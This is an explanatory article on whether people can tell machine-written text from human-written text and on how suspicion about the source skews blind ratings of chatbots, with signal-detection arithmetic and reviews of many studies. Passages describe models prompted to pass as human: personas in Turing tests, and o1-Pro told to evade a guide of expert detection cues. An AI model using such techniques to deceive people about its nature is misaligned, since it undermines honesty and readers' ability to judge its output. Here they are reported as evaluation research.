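# Telling machine-written answers from human-written ones, and what suspicion does to ratings of chatbots

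## Guessing who wrote an answer and rating it blind

Chatbots are programs that answer people in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to act as assistants. To find out whether a chatbot's medical advice or words of comfort are any good, researchers often ask people to score them. A score of 4 out of 5 means little on its own, so many researchers include human-written answers to the same questions for comparison. The raters, the people who score, rank or classify the texts, see both kinds, and in many studies they aren't told which is which.

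Blind rating is used because many people already hold opinions about AI, and a rater who knows that a machine wrote an answer may mark it down or up for that reason alone. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of workplace tasks, depends on blind rating for its headline figures. For 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by a human professional, taking over an hour per comparison on average. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review of 142 studies, found that 41 reported blind rating, 20 reported open rating and 80 did not report either.

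Raters may recognise a chatbot by its style even when its name is hidden. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, five doctors and nurses scored six chatbots labelled Model 1 to Model 6, after the researchers had removed identifying cues where they could. The researchers still did not guarantee that the blinding worked, because a rater might recognise a system from its phrasing, its structure or the way it presented sources. Drug trials have the same difficulty. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, recommends that trialists describe how similar the treatments were in appearance, smell and taste, and mentions using special flavours to mask a distinctive taste. The equivalent for a chatbot study would be to match answers in length, layout and tone. Researchers can test whether raters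 recognised the source by asking them to guess it, which is called a blinding check.

### Actual, stated and suspected source

Take a short answer to someone who asks whether a clicking knee means they should stop running:

> Clicking without pain or swelling is usually harmless. I'd suggest easing off for a week or two, and seeing a doctor if it starts to hurt.

If a nurse wrote an answer, the nurse is its actual source. A researcher might print "Written by an AI system" above it, which makes an AI system the stated source, also called the label, even though it is false. If the researcher prints nothing and a reader decides that the even tone and the closing advice to see a doctor sound like a chatbot, a chatbot is the suspected source for that reader.

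Researchers control an answer's actual source and its stated source, but they can learn which source a reader suspects only by asking. The cleanest experiments on the subject keep the words the same, change only the stated source, and call the resulting change in ratings the label effect. But a blind evaluation has no label, so raters form any beliefs about the source themselves, partly from the text they are scoring.

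### Three routes from source to rating

A rating can depend on the source simply because one answer is better. The machine's advice on the knee may be more accurate, or the nurse's may be clearer. This can happen even if raters never guess who wrote the answers, and a blind evaluation is meant to measure this difference in quality.

Suspicion can also affect blind ratings. If something in the style, such as a bulleted list, makes raters suspect a machine, they may score the answer lower (or higher). Experiments that vary the stated source show that beliefs about it can change ratings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery in which some readers were told that a named poet had written each poem and others that an AI program had. Readers given a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. That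 probably overstates the effect of believing that the author is human, since readers may have known the poets' names.

In the third route, raters judge an answer's quality first and guess its author from that. Those who find it empty conclude that a machine wrote it, and those who find it moving credit a person. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied this habit in 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Some reviewers had concrete grounds for suspicion, such as an author who did not seem to exist or leftover ChatGPT responses in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic or shallow writing. Readers of poems show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues sorted 5,238 of their explanations for their verdicts by keyword. Explanations that praised a poem's beauty, emotion or meaning came with a verdict of "human" 90% of the time, compared with 7% for those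 that called it generic or soulless.

A plain blind comparison cannot separate the last two routes. Suppose a study finds that answers raters suspect of being machine-written score one point lower than the rest. Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or the raters may have disliked the answers first and then guessed that a machine wrote them. Both explanations fit the same table of ratings and guesses. In the poetry experiment, 230 readers received no information about authors, rated each poem and then guessed its source. Each extra point of rating went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of the guess "human", and poems that a reader believed human-written scored 0.89 points above those the same reader believed machine-written. This gap is close to the label effect of 0.81, but because the readers formed these beliefs themselves, the similarity does not show whether belief affected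 the ratings or the ratings affected belief.

Asking for the rating first does not help much either, because a reader can form a suspicion in the opening line, before giving the rating. Chen and colleagues add that some impression of the text, such as a sense that somebody meant it, may both raise the rating and make readers more likely to guess that a human wrote it. People may also like their two answers to agree. Chen and colleagues advise manipulating either readers' belief about who wrote the text or their experience of it, while keeping the text the same. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result from a study with 69 readers of research abstracts. The readers who had to guess the source gave ratings in line with their guesses, which could mean that they were prejudiced against machine-written text or that they inferred the author from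 the quality.

In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), readers of haiku identified the source at close to chance level, although their ratings followed the source they perceived. The researchers argue that readers weren't inferring the source from quality, because if they had simply blamed machines for bad poems, they would have recognised the machine's poems more often than chance. That follows only if the machine's poems were worse. In the Porter and Machery experiment, readers preferred the machine's poems, 5.30 to 4.18, so anyone who took quality as a sign of a human author was bound to guess badly, and accuracy was 47%. Readers can therefore rely heavily on quality and still guess at about chance level.

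Medicine has faced this problem for longer. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a 2026 trial, 26 patients correctly guessed that they were on placebo, and 20 of them gave lack of improvement as a reason, alone or together with few or no side effects. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* (2014) describes the general problem of telling whether a drug's effectiveness reveals which treatment was given or whether knowing the treatment makes the drug look effective. Because nobody had resolved this, the CONSORT group stopped requiring trialists to report how well their blinding had worked.

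### Measuring how well readers guess

How much suspicion can distort a comparison depends on which texts readers suspect, so we need to measure their guesses. Suppose a reader sees 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts, and calls 60 of the machine texts and 20 of the human texts machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the reader calls machine-written, here 60%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader calls machine-written, here 20%. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 60 plus 80 out of 200, or 70%.

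Accuracy mixes two things, how well a reader can tell the texts apart and how ready that reader is to accuse. Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that every text gives the reader some impression of artificiality, that machine-written texts give a stronger one on average, and that the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reader calls a text machine-written when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

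d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the reader above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. A d′ of 0 means chance performance. If the same reader becomes more cautious and accuses only 5% of human texts, with d′ still at 1.1, the true positive rate drops to 29% and accuracy to 62%, even though the reader is as able to tell the texts apart as before.

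If a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which easily happens when a rater sees only a few texts, z is infinite. In such cases, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the count of accusations and 1 to the number of texts, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. d′ is negative when raters call a larger share of the human texts machine-written than of the machine texts. The poetry readers called 39% of the machine's poems and 45% of the human ones machine-written, which gives a d′ of roughly −0.15.

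None of these numbers says how far to trust an accusation. That depends also on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts in the pile. Here is the first reader again, with 60% true and 20% false positives, working through 1,000 texts:

| Machine-written texts in the pile | Accusations | Wrong accusations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 520 | 40 (8%) | 64% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 (25%) | 70% |
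| 20% | 280 | 160 (57%) | 76% |
| 10% | 240 | 180 (75%) | 78% |

If one text in ten is machine-written, three of every four texts that the reader calls machine-written are actually human. Overall accuracy is still higher than with an even mix, because most texts are human and the reader usually identifies those correctly. A reader who called every text human would be right 90% of the time. Laboratory results from an even mix therefore apply poorly to a classroom or an inbox where machine-written text is rare.

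A sensible reader who knows what share of the texts came from an AI adjusts the threshold for calling a text machine-written. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the researchers told language models acting as judges that this share was 20%, 50% or 80%. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge should raise the log-odds of "machine-written" for every text by ln 16, or 2.77, and d′ should not change. Human raters in a blind study seldom know the share, so each relies on their own guess.

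The true and false positive rates can also be used to estimate roughly how much suspicion distorts the comparison. If suspicion takes a fixed penalty off a rating, it lowers the machine's average relative to the human one by the penalty times the gap between the two rates. With a penalty of 0.8 points, about the label effect on the poems, and a gap of 60% minus 20%, the machine's answers lose 0.32 points relative to the human ones. If the two sets tie in such a study, the machine's answers are better. When raters guess badly, the penalty falls about equally on both sets, so it can be very unfair to single answers and still barely change the overall comparison. For the poetry readers the gap was minus 6 percentage points, so suspicion would have moved the comparison by only 0.05 points, against a lead of 1.12 for the machine.

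Text can hold clues to its source even when people guess badly. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) paired human answers with answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and from GPT-5, released in August 2025. The questions concerned short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding, and the researchers kept only correct answers so that mistakes could not reveal the source. More than 3,800 people each judged one pair. For GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 when they had to find the machine's answer and 1.10 when they had to find the human's. For GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. (Under the standard model, a person of the same ability scores about 1.4 times higher on pairs than on single texts.) Yet a simple statistical classifier using twelve features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, still identified the source in 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. Most readers missed or misread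 the clues, though a more practised rater might not.

### Naturalness as a source guess

Some evaluations ask raters to guess who wrote a text without calling it a guess. A naturalness rating, for example, measures how much a text reads like something a person would write or say, though the name suggests a quality of the prose, like clarity. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) reviewed 105 papers and found more than 27 criteria, often with confusing names. They recommended five as standards, and defined naturalness as "the plausibility of the response generated by a human". Their definition of "humanness" is nearly the same. One paper they reviewed measured "fluency" by asking how likely a response was to have come from a human. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) also treats naturalness and "human likeliness" as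 one criterion, for computer-generated text in general.

Some evaluations of newer systems still mix up how natural a dialogue seems with whether the speaker is human. In *clem*, a benchmark for systems that book restaurants, hotels and trains, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) had language models score naturalness from 1 to 5 as "resemblance to human". A 5 means the speaker is most likely human, and a 4 means the speaker seems human but in some details "somewhat resembles AI". The benchmark also includes what they call a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether people can tell them from humans. In this test, a human annotator saw two dialogues and picked the one that seemed more natural.

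On a scale like this, a machine's answers may score low only because raters recognised them as machine-written. Typing errors were a mark of the human answers in the pairs that Zhao and colleagues collected, so a rater who applied the definition faithfully would even have to count a misspelling in an answer's favour. The scores also cannot serve as independent evidence that suspicion lowers quality ratings, because the definition itself requires a rater who suspects a machine to give the answer a low mark for naturalness.

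## Ordinary readers judging one text at a time

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer or a stranger's post usually has nothing to compare it with. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, measured how well people recognise machine-written text under these conditions. They collected 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by language models, and had 214 participants label them as human-written or AI-generated. After quality screening, they kept 7,943 of the 9,164 judgments, about 16 per text. Participants were right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and slightly favoured the "human" label.

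An accuracy of 59% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, so the two bell curves share roughly four fifths of their area. With an even mix of texts, readers judge machine-written texts to be machine-written 18 percentage points more often than they do human-written ones. If suspicion lowered an answer's rating by 0.8 points, about as much as the label did for the poems, then among raters like these it would lower the average rating of machine answers by only 0.14 points more than that of human answers.

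Participants did better on factual genres and on those with a fixed structure than on more complex ones. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text and on their personal characteristics, though not on age. Practice hardly helped, with a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same material, so the texts contained clues that most readers missed. The same was true of the GPT-5 answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

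Participants could also pick descriptors to justify their verdicts. Those who described a text as monotonous or incoherent tended to judge it "AI-generated". These are criticisms of quality, so some participants may have blamed a machine for writing they disliked. The descriptors they chose had very little to do with whether their verdicts were correct. None of the linguistic features the researchers measured in the texts had a robust effect on the verdicts after statistical correction.

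An earlier experiment with older models produced almost the same average. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) asked 187 members of the public to judge short texts of the kind found on blogs and social media. They were right 57% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.40. They recognised 61% of the human texts but only 53% of the AI ones, so they too leaned towards "human". Accuracy was 60% on topics of general interest and 54% on science. The researchers suspect that participants knew too little about how people write about science. That would also explain why factual texts can be easy to judge in one study and hard in another.

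Participants' accuracy varied widely. The best tenth were right more than 70% of the time. Those who scored well on a test of nonverbal reasoning tended to do better, while empathy made no difference. People who spent more time on their phones and on social media were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones. Readers who often use language models for their own writing can do far better than any of these groups. An average of 57% is therefore little help in predicting how well a panel of three or four raters will do.

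Chein and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to share texts they took to be human-written than the rest, with average scores of 37.5 and 33.3. AI texts that passed for human did at least as well as human texts that participants recognised as such, at 38.4 and 36.7. Willingness to share followed the suspected source more closely than the actual one. But liking a text may have made participants both more willing to share it and more likely to judge it human, so this does not show that suspicion reduced their willingness to share.

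### News and short stories

Other researchers have found that readers cannot tell the difference at all. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people on a website called JudgeGPT to rate news fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". A second slider ran from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", which kept the two questions separate, since a machine can write an accurate report and a person can invent one. The machine texts came from six models, from GPT-4o down to small open ones such as Mistral 7B, all released before 2025. In 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, human and machine texts did not differ significantly in their scores on the first slider (p = 0.38). Each model's average score was between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

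This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments divide in the same way, only about 46 concern human texts. A comparison with so few could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is roughly the sensitivity that Chein and colleagues found. The averages near the middle of the scale reflect how readily people suspect a machine, but without enough judgments of human texts to compare, they are little evidence of whether people suspect the right texts.

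The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that every participant judged at least five fragments, but 1,054 people would then have produced at least 5,270 judgments, so I would treat its other findings with caution too.

Participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35). Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues also sorted participants into "Skeptics", who gave low scores to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. The two groups have different thresholds but may be equally able to tell machine-written text from human-written text.

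Evidence from short stories suggests that readers notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) ran two guessing tests with about 900 people in total. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each person read two stories on the same theme, one by a human author and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick the human one. Seeing a pair should make the task easier than judging one story alone, but readers were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026).

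The preprint describes these results as no better than chance, but 39% is well below chance. If about 450 people took that test and made one choice each, random guessing would rarely produce a figure under 45%. The study's first experiment, in which 1,682 people rated stories under a true or false label, suggests a reason. ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, and believing that a person had written them added a further 3%. Readers who preferred ChatGPT's story and assumed the better one was human would pick wrongly, much as the poetry readers did.

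In Sears and Weisberg's tests, people with experience of AI systems guessed better, but people with experience of literature did not. Working professionally with language does not seem to guarantee accurate guesses either. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a person. The average ratings were inconclusive, though 16.2% of the translators distinguished the machine's stories from the human one.

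### The signs that readers trust

Readers struggled to identify machine-written text even before ChatGPT existed. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained readers to rate five passages each on a four-point scale, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Anyone who did not choose the first option had to say what would make the passage seem more human. The readers could not tell stories, news and recipes by GPT-3, a 2020 model, from human ones. Brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most, and the reasons they gave often contradicted one another.

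Readers can also agree with one another and be wrong. For *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman had 4,600 participants read job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Route Fifty's *People can only tell if AI wrote something 50% of the time* (2023) puts their accuracy at 50 to 52%, but Fronteras Desk's *People can’t tell AI-generated profiles from human ones* reports that they often reached the same verdicts. They probably shared a few false rules of thumb, such as treating first-person writing, dwelling on past events or mentions of family as signs of a human author. By the first of these rules, "I'd suggest" in the answer about the clicking knee would count as a sign of a human author. Hancock warned that a model could exploit such assumptions and seem "more human than human".

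Shared errors are a bigger problem for an evaluation than random ones, which largely cancel out in an average over many raters who each suspect different answers. If most raters distrust impersonal writing, an impersonal answer gets lower marks from most of them, and recruiting more raters of the same kind does not help.

In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether researchers could spot AI-written replies to open questions in online surveys. Their participants were right 76% of the time. Text structure was among the reasons they gave most often, but some took good structure as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. Lebrun and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Hämäläinen and colleagues that used open-ended answers too, but there readers did slightly worse than chance,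 recognising only 40% of the AI texts and 54% of the human ones.

Experience with ChatGPT has not led readers to agree on the signs of machine writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) asked students what made a text seem AI-generated. Some named flowery, advanced words and long, overly detailed sentences, while others named plain vocabulary and short sentences. Some took errors as evidence of a machine, and others took the absence of errors as evidence. Both the students and a group of Wikipedia editors also gave circular reasons, such as calling a text "AI-y" or "soulless".

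A sign is useful only if it occurs more often in one kind of text than in the other. Suppose that 40% of the machine's answers contain a bulleted list and 10% of the human answers do. A list then multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the answer by four. If lists are equally common in both, finding one doesn't change the odds, however robotic it feels. Lancaster University uses a quiz on hotel reviews to find out which signs readers rely on and whether those signs are reliable. The university's *Text editions* reports 7,066 scored responses by 20 July 2026, with an average of 9.71 out of 15, or about 65%. Participants mentioned fluency, blandness and a lack of specific detail, but the university's *Original editions* notes that human reviews can have all of these too.

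### Answers to questions

Chatbot evaluations mostly concern answers to questions, and some readers have been much better at telling whether a person or a machine wrote those. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), built HC3, a collection of questions with answers from people and ChatGPT, and tested a small group of volunteers on it. Frequent users of ChatGPT, whom the researchers called experts, were right about 80% of the time on single English answers and about 90% on pairs. Amateurs who had never heard of ChatGPT were right about half the time on single answers.

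The experts' gain from seeing pairs is close to what signal detection theory predicts, since someone who scores 80% on single texts should score nearly 90% on pairs. Their experience made a much larger difference than seeing pairs did. In the study by Chein and colleagues, participants were right 78% of the time when picking which of two social media comments a human wrote. Their average d′ of 0.40 on single texts would give only 61% on pairs. The comments must have been easier to judge, or direct comparison helped in a way the model leaves out.

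Medical answers can be even easier to tell apart. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, a 2025 study, readers correctly identified 154 of 160 answers by human specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots, including Claude 3 and Gemini. Their true positive rate was 70%, their false positive rate was 4%, and their d′ was about 2.3. When they called an answer machine-written, they were right 95% of the time. Hiding the names would achieve little in a rating study with such readers. If they took 0.8 points off each answer they suspected was machine-written, the chatbots' average would fall by 0.53 points relative to the specialists', enough to reverse a close result.

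One plausible explanation is post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that raters prefer. GPT-3 mostly continued a passage in the style it was given, whereas a chatbot has a default manner that frequent users can learn. A specialist's reply to a patient may differ considerably from that manner, and the manner is less noticeable in a short story. The advantage may be shrinking, though, since GPT-5 was harder to recognise than GPT-4 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

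### Live conversation

Unlike the reader of a finished text, the interrogator in a Turing test can question the author. In the three-party version, the interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Two such tests from 2025 reached opposite results. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators had five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues set no time limit and tested GPT-4 Turbo, which fooled only one participant. More time gives an interrogator more chances to catch a slip, and GPT-4 Turbo was also an older model than GPT-4.5. Instructions mattered too. Jones and Bergen had told their two successful models to play a particular kind of person, and without that persona GPT-4.5 won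 only 36% of the time. GPT-4o, which is closer in age to GPT-4 Turbo and also played without the persona, won 21% of the time, so interrogators usually caught it even in five minutes. The results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, but because the tests differed in time limit, model and instructions, comparing them does not show how much each contributed.

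## Five experienced readers and 300 articles

Guo and colleagues found that frequent users of ChatGPT recognised its answers far more often than newcomers did. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) examined how good such readers can get. They collected 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, a language model wrote a counterpart, given the same title and subtitle and about the same target length. Readers judged the resulting 300 articles, which averaged about 730 words, in five rounds of 60.

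Each round mixed 30 human articles with their 30 machine-written counterparts in random order. Readers did not see the titles and did not know that the articles came in pairs. For every article, they judged whether a human or a machine had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained their judgment in a paragraph. Nobody told them whether they were right. They usually had a week for each round and could take breaks, which probably helped, since Loth and colleagues found that accuracy fell after about 30 judgments.

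### Finding the experts

Five freelancers judged the first 60 articles. Four of them did little better than chance, but the fifth, an editor who worked on machine-written text every day, got 58 right. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more freelancers like the editor, all of whom had a background in editing or writing, often used language models and had edited their output. The recruits first judged five articles, each misjudged by at least three of the original freelancers. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60. Four of those reached the required score of 54 and joined the first editor as the five "experts".

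This selection is evidence that some people can recognise machine-written articles almost without error, and that such people aren't very rare among editors who work with language models. Russell and colleagues kept only the best readers, so the results are weak evidence of how well frequent users do on average. The results also don't show that practice creates the skill. Six of the ten recruits had the right background and still fell short, although five of those six failed on unusually hard articles and some might have passed the full round.

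Of the four non-experts, one used chatbots every day, though not for writing, and two others wrote for a living. Neither daily use nor professional writing was enough to make these three people good at recognising machine-written text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested 254 Czech speakers and found no link between how often people used language models and how well they recognised machine-written text. But they asked only about use in general, so they could not tell whether writing and editing with a model helps.

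Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to spot machine-written text either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which specialists judged texts from their own field. Experienced coaches often failed to tell machine-written half-marathon plans from human ones, and eight spine surgeons could not tell whether a person or a machine had written applicants' personal statements.

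Some groups of readers may include many people like the five experts, even though nobody selected them. Dibia points out that people who buy books about AI probably often write with it too, so when they claim in Amazon reviews that a book is AI-written, some of them may have actually recognized AI writing.

### The results, round by round

In round one, the non-experts labeled 56.7% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, along with about 52% of the human-written ones. The experts did so for 92.7% of the machine-written articles and 3 to 4% of the human-written ones. Russell and colleagues report false positive rates of 52.5% for non-experts and 3.3% for experts in their text, but 51.7% and 4.0% in a table, a difference of one judgment for each group. The experts' individual scores average 3.3%, which matches the figure in the text.

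These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.3 for the experts, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the members of the public Chein and Kalashnikova tested. At 3.3, the two bell curves share only a tenth of their area. Yet the non-experts were almost as confident as the experts, averaging 4.03 out of 5 against 4.39. So asking raters how sure they are would be a poor way to find out which of them can recognise the source.

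If raters like the experts took 0.8 points off every answer they suspected, the machine's average would fall by 0.72 points relative to the human average, which is almost the whole penalty. With raters like the non-experts, it would fall by about 0.03 points.

Round one flatters the experts, because only people who scored at least 54 out of 60 on those articles could join the group. The later rounds don't have this problem:

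| Round | Writer of the machine articles | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate | Mistakes by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 3 | GPT-4o, with paraphrasing | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 |
| 4 | o1-Pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 |
| 5 | o1-Pro, with instructions to seem human | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 |

All these models date from before 2025. For round three, GPT-4o also paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. This did not help them escape notice. The experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations, compared with 70% for the plain GPT-4o articles, perhaps because the model added more of its usual words when paraphrasing. For round five, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list what they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide and told o1-Pro to write articles that would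 fool a reader who had the guide. The experts became less confident, but four of the five still caught at least 87% of the machine's articles.

### Why a majority errs less than one reader

On average, each expert made 28 mistakes over the 300 articles, and even the best made 12. The majority verdict of the five was wrong only once. Suppose each reader misses a machine-written article with probability e, independently of the others. The panel misses it only if at least three readers do, which happens with probability

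10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three readers out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. In round one the average expert missed 7.3% of the machine-written articles, or one in 14. Putting 0.073 into the formula gives 0.35%, or about one in 290.

Voting helps weak readers much less. If each of five readers is wrong 41% of the time, like the public in the experiment by Kalashnikova and colleagues, their majority is still wrong 33% of the time. Voting also fails when readers share the same false rules of thumb, because five votes are then little more accurate than one.

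The experts paid attention to different things, which should make their errors more independent. Only Annotator 1 noticed that the machines kept reusing the same names. Annotators 2 and 3 emphasised grammar and lists of three, Annotator 4 looked at the flow and the choice of detail, and Annotator 5 asked whether quotations sounded natural. If their errors were independent, the majority would be expected to misjudge about 1.3 of the 300 articles, given each expert's error rate in each round. The majority misjudged one, which fits, but a single mistake is too little evidence to establish independence.

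That mistake also shows how a majority vote can fail when several voters look for the same signs. The article, written by o1-Pro, described how a new observatory might find a hidden planet in the solar system. The three experts who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few signs of machine writing, judged it human-written, and outvoted the other two.

A majority vote improves detection, but it does not keep suspicion from biasing a blind evaluation. Raters score articles according to their own suspicion, so the average rating depends on the average true and false positive rates, regardless of the majority's verdict. In round five, the majority classified every article correctly, while the average gap between the two rates was 67 percentage points. A 0.8-point penalty for suspected articles would then lower the machine's average rating by 0.53 points relative to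 the human articles, compared with 0.72 in round one.

### When a reader's method stops working

Two experts lost much of their skill when the model changed. One of them, Annotator 2, relied heavily on words that AI overuses and had never used Claude. In round two, this reader caught 80% of the machine-written articles but mislabeled 30% of the human ones as machine-written, and d′ fell from about 3.8 to 1.3. Three other experts had also never used Claude, but each caught at least 96.7% of its articles. Much of what they had learned from ChatGPT therefore applied to a different company's model.

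Annotator 3 did much worse on o1-Pro's articles, with a true positive rate that fell from 93.3% in round three to 16.7% in round four and 0% in round five. Annotator 3 had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used them often. This reader's explanations never mentioned formality in rounds two and three, but 67% of them did in round four and 83% in round five. In the last round, Annotator 3 marked only one of the 60 articles as machine-written, and did so incorrectly.

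Nobody told Annotator 3 about these errors, so Annotator 3 had no reason to change method. Raters in chatbot studies usually aren't told about their mistakes either. Someone who easily recognised last year's models may not realise that they are mistaking a new model's answers for human ones, and a researcher who knows only the rater's past record won't find out.

### The cues the experts used

Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' 1,500 explanations by cue. The table lists the more common cues, each with an example of what the experts took as a sign of machine writing.

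| Cue | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Frequent use of "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", or lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No slips, and no dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, humourless prose, or failed wit such as penguins that "stand on their own flippers" |
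| Quotations | 22.3% | Everyone interviewed speaks in the same formal voice |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Long explanations of points that need none |
| Formatting | 15.0% | Bold list items and paragraphs of similar length |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | A cheerful summary of the whole article |
| Formality | 12.3% | No contractions, slang or filler words |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | Interviews with Dr. Emily Carter and Dr. Sarah Thompson |
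| Tone | 9.3% | Everything is "inspirational" or "stunning", with no hint of controversy |

The percentages in the table show how often the experts mentioned each cue, not how well it worked. They include wrong verdicts, and an expert could use a cue as evidence for either source. For example, an expert might cite short, choppy sentences as evidence of a human author. Vocabulary was the most common cue, but it also featured in 31% of the explanations for false accusations, usually because a human author had written "delve" or "crucial". Names appear in only 11.7% of explanations, even though 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained the name Emily or Sarah. If 5% of human articles did too, which is only a guess, finding one of these names would multiply the odds that a machine wrote the article by 13 or 14.

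Several of these cues are also faults in the writing, so an expert may mark an article down for being dull rather than because they suspect a machine wrote it.

The list comes from American journalism, and not all of it applies to chatbots' answers or to other languages. An answer about a clicking knee contains no interviews and probably doesn't mention a Dr. Carter. It's also much shorter than 730 words, so it has room for fewer cues. Readers can still look at formatting, tone and whether the ending is tidy, and the readers of retina answers reached a d′ of about 2.3.

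### What misled the non-experts

The non-experts looked at some of the same features as the experts but misinterpreted them. The experts knew which particular words the models overused, while the non-experts took any rare or fancy word as a sign of a machine and so suspected magazine writers with large vocabularies. The human articles contained more grammatical errors than the machine-written ones, even after professional editing, but the non-experts expected people to make fewer.

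Finally, the non-experts attributed any text with a neutral tone to a machine. News and science writers often aim for that tone, so this rule led to many false accusations. Raters who followed it would also suspect a doctor who answers a patient's question in a calm, factual way, and would penalise the doctors in a study that compares them with chatbots.

### Can readers learn to do this?

The experts received no training, so we can't tell from their results whether other people could learn to match them. In earlier studies, brief instruction barely helped the readers Clark and colleagues tested, and immediate feedback did not help Jakesch and colleagues' participants.

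Milička and colleagues had more success. They showed each Czech participant 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, both continuing the same text. Half the participants learned after each pair which passage was human, while the others received no results until the end. Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without, which for paired choices corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55 and 0.19. Each further pair raised the odds of a right answer by about 5% in the feedback group and made no clear difference in the other.

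Feedback helped, but the participants' d′ stayed far below 3.3. Seventeen short pairs are very little practice compared with years of editing, and a 100-word passage contains fewer cues than an article, so the experiment does not show how much training could improve detection.

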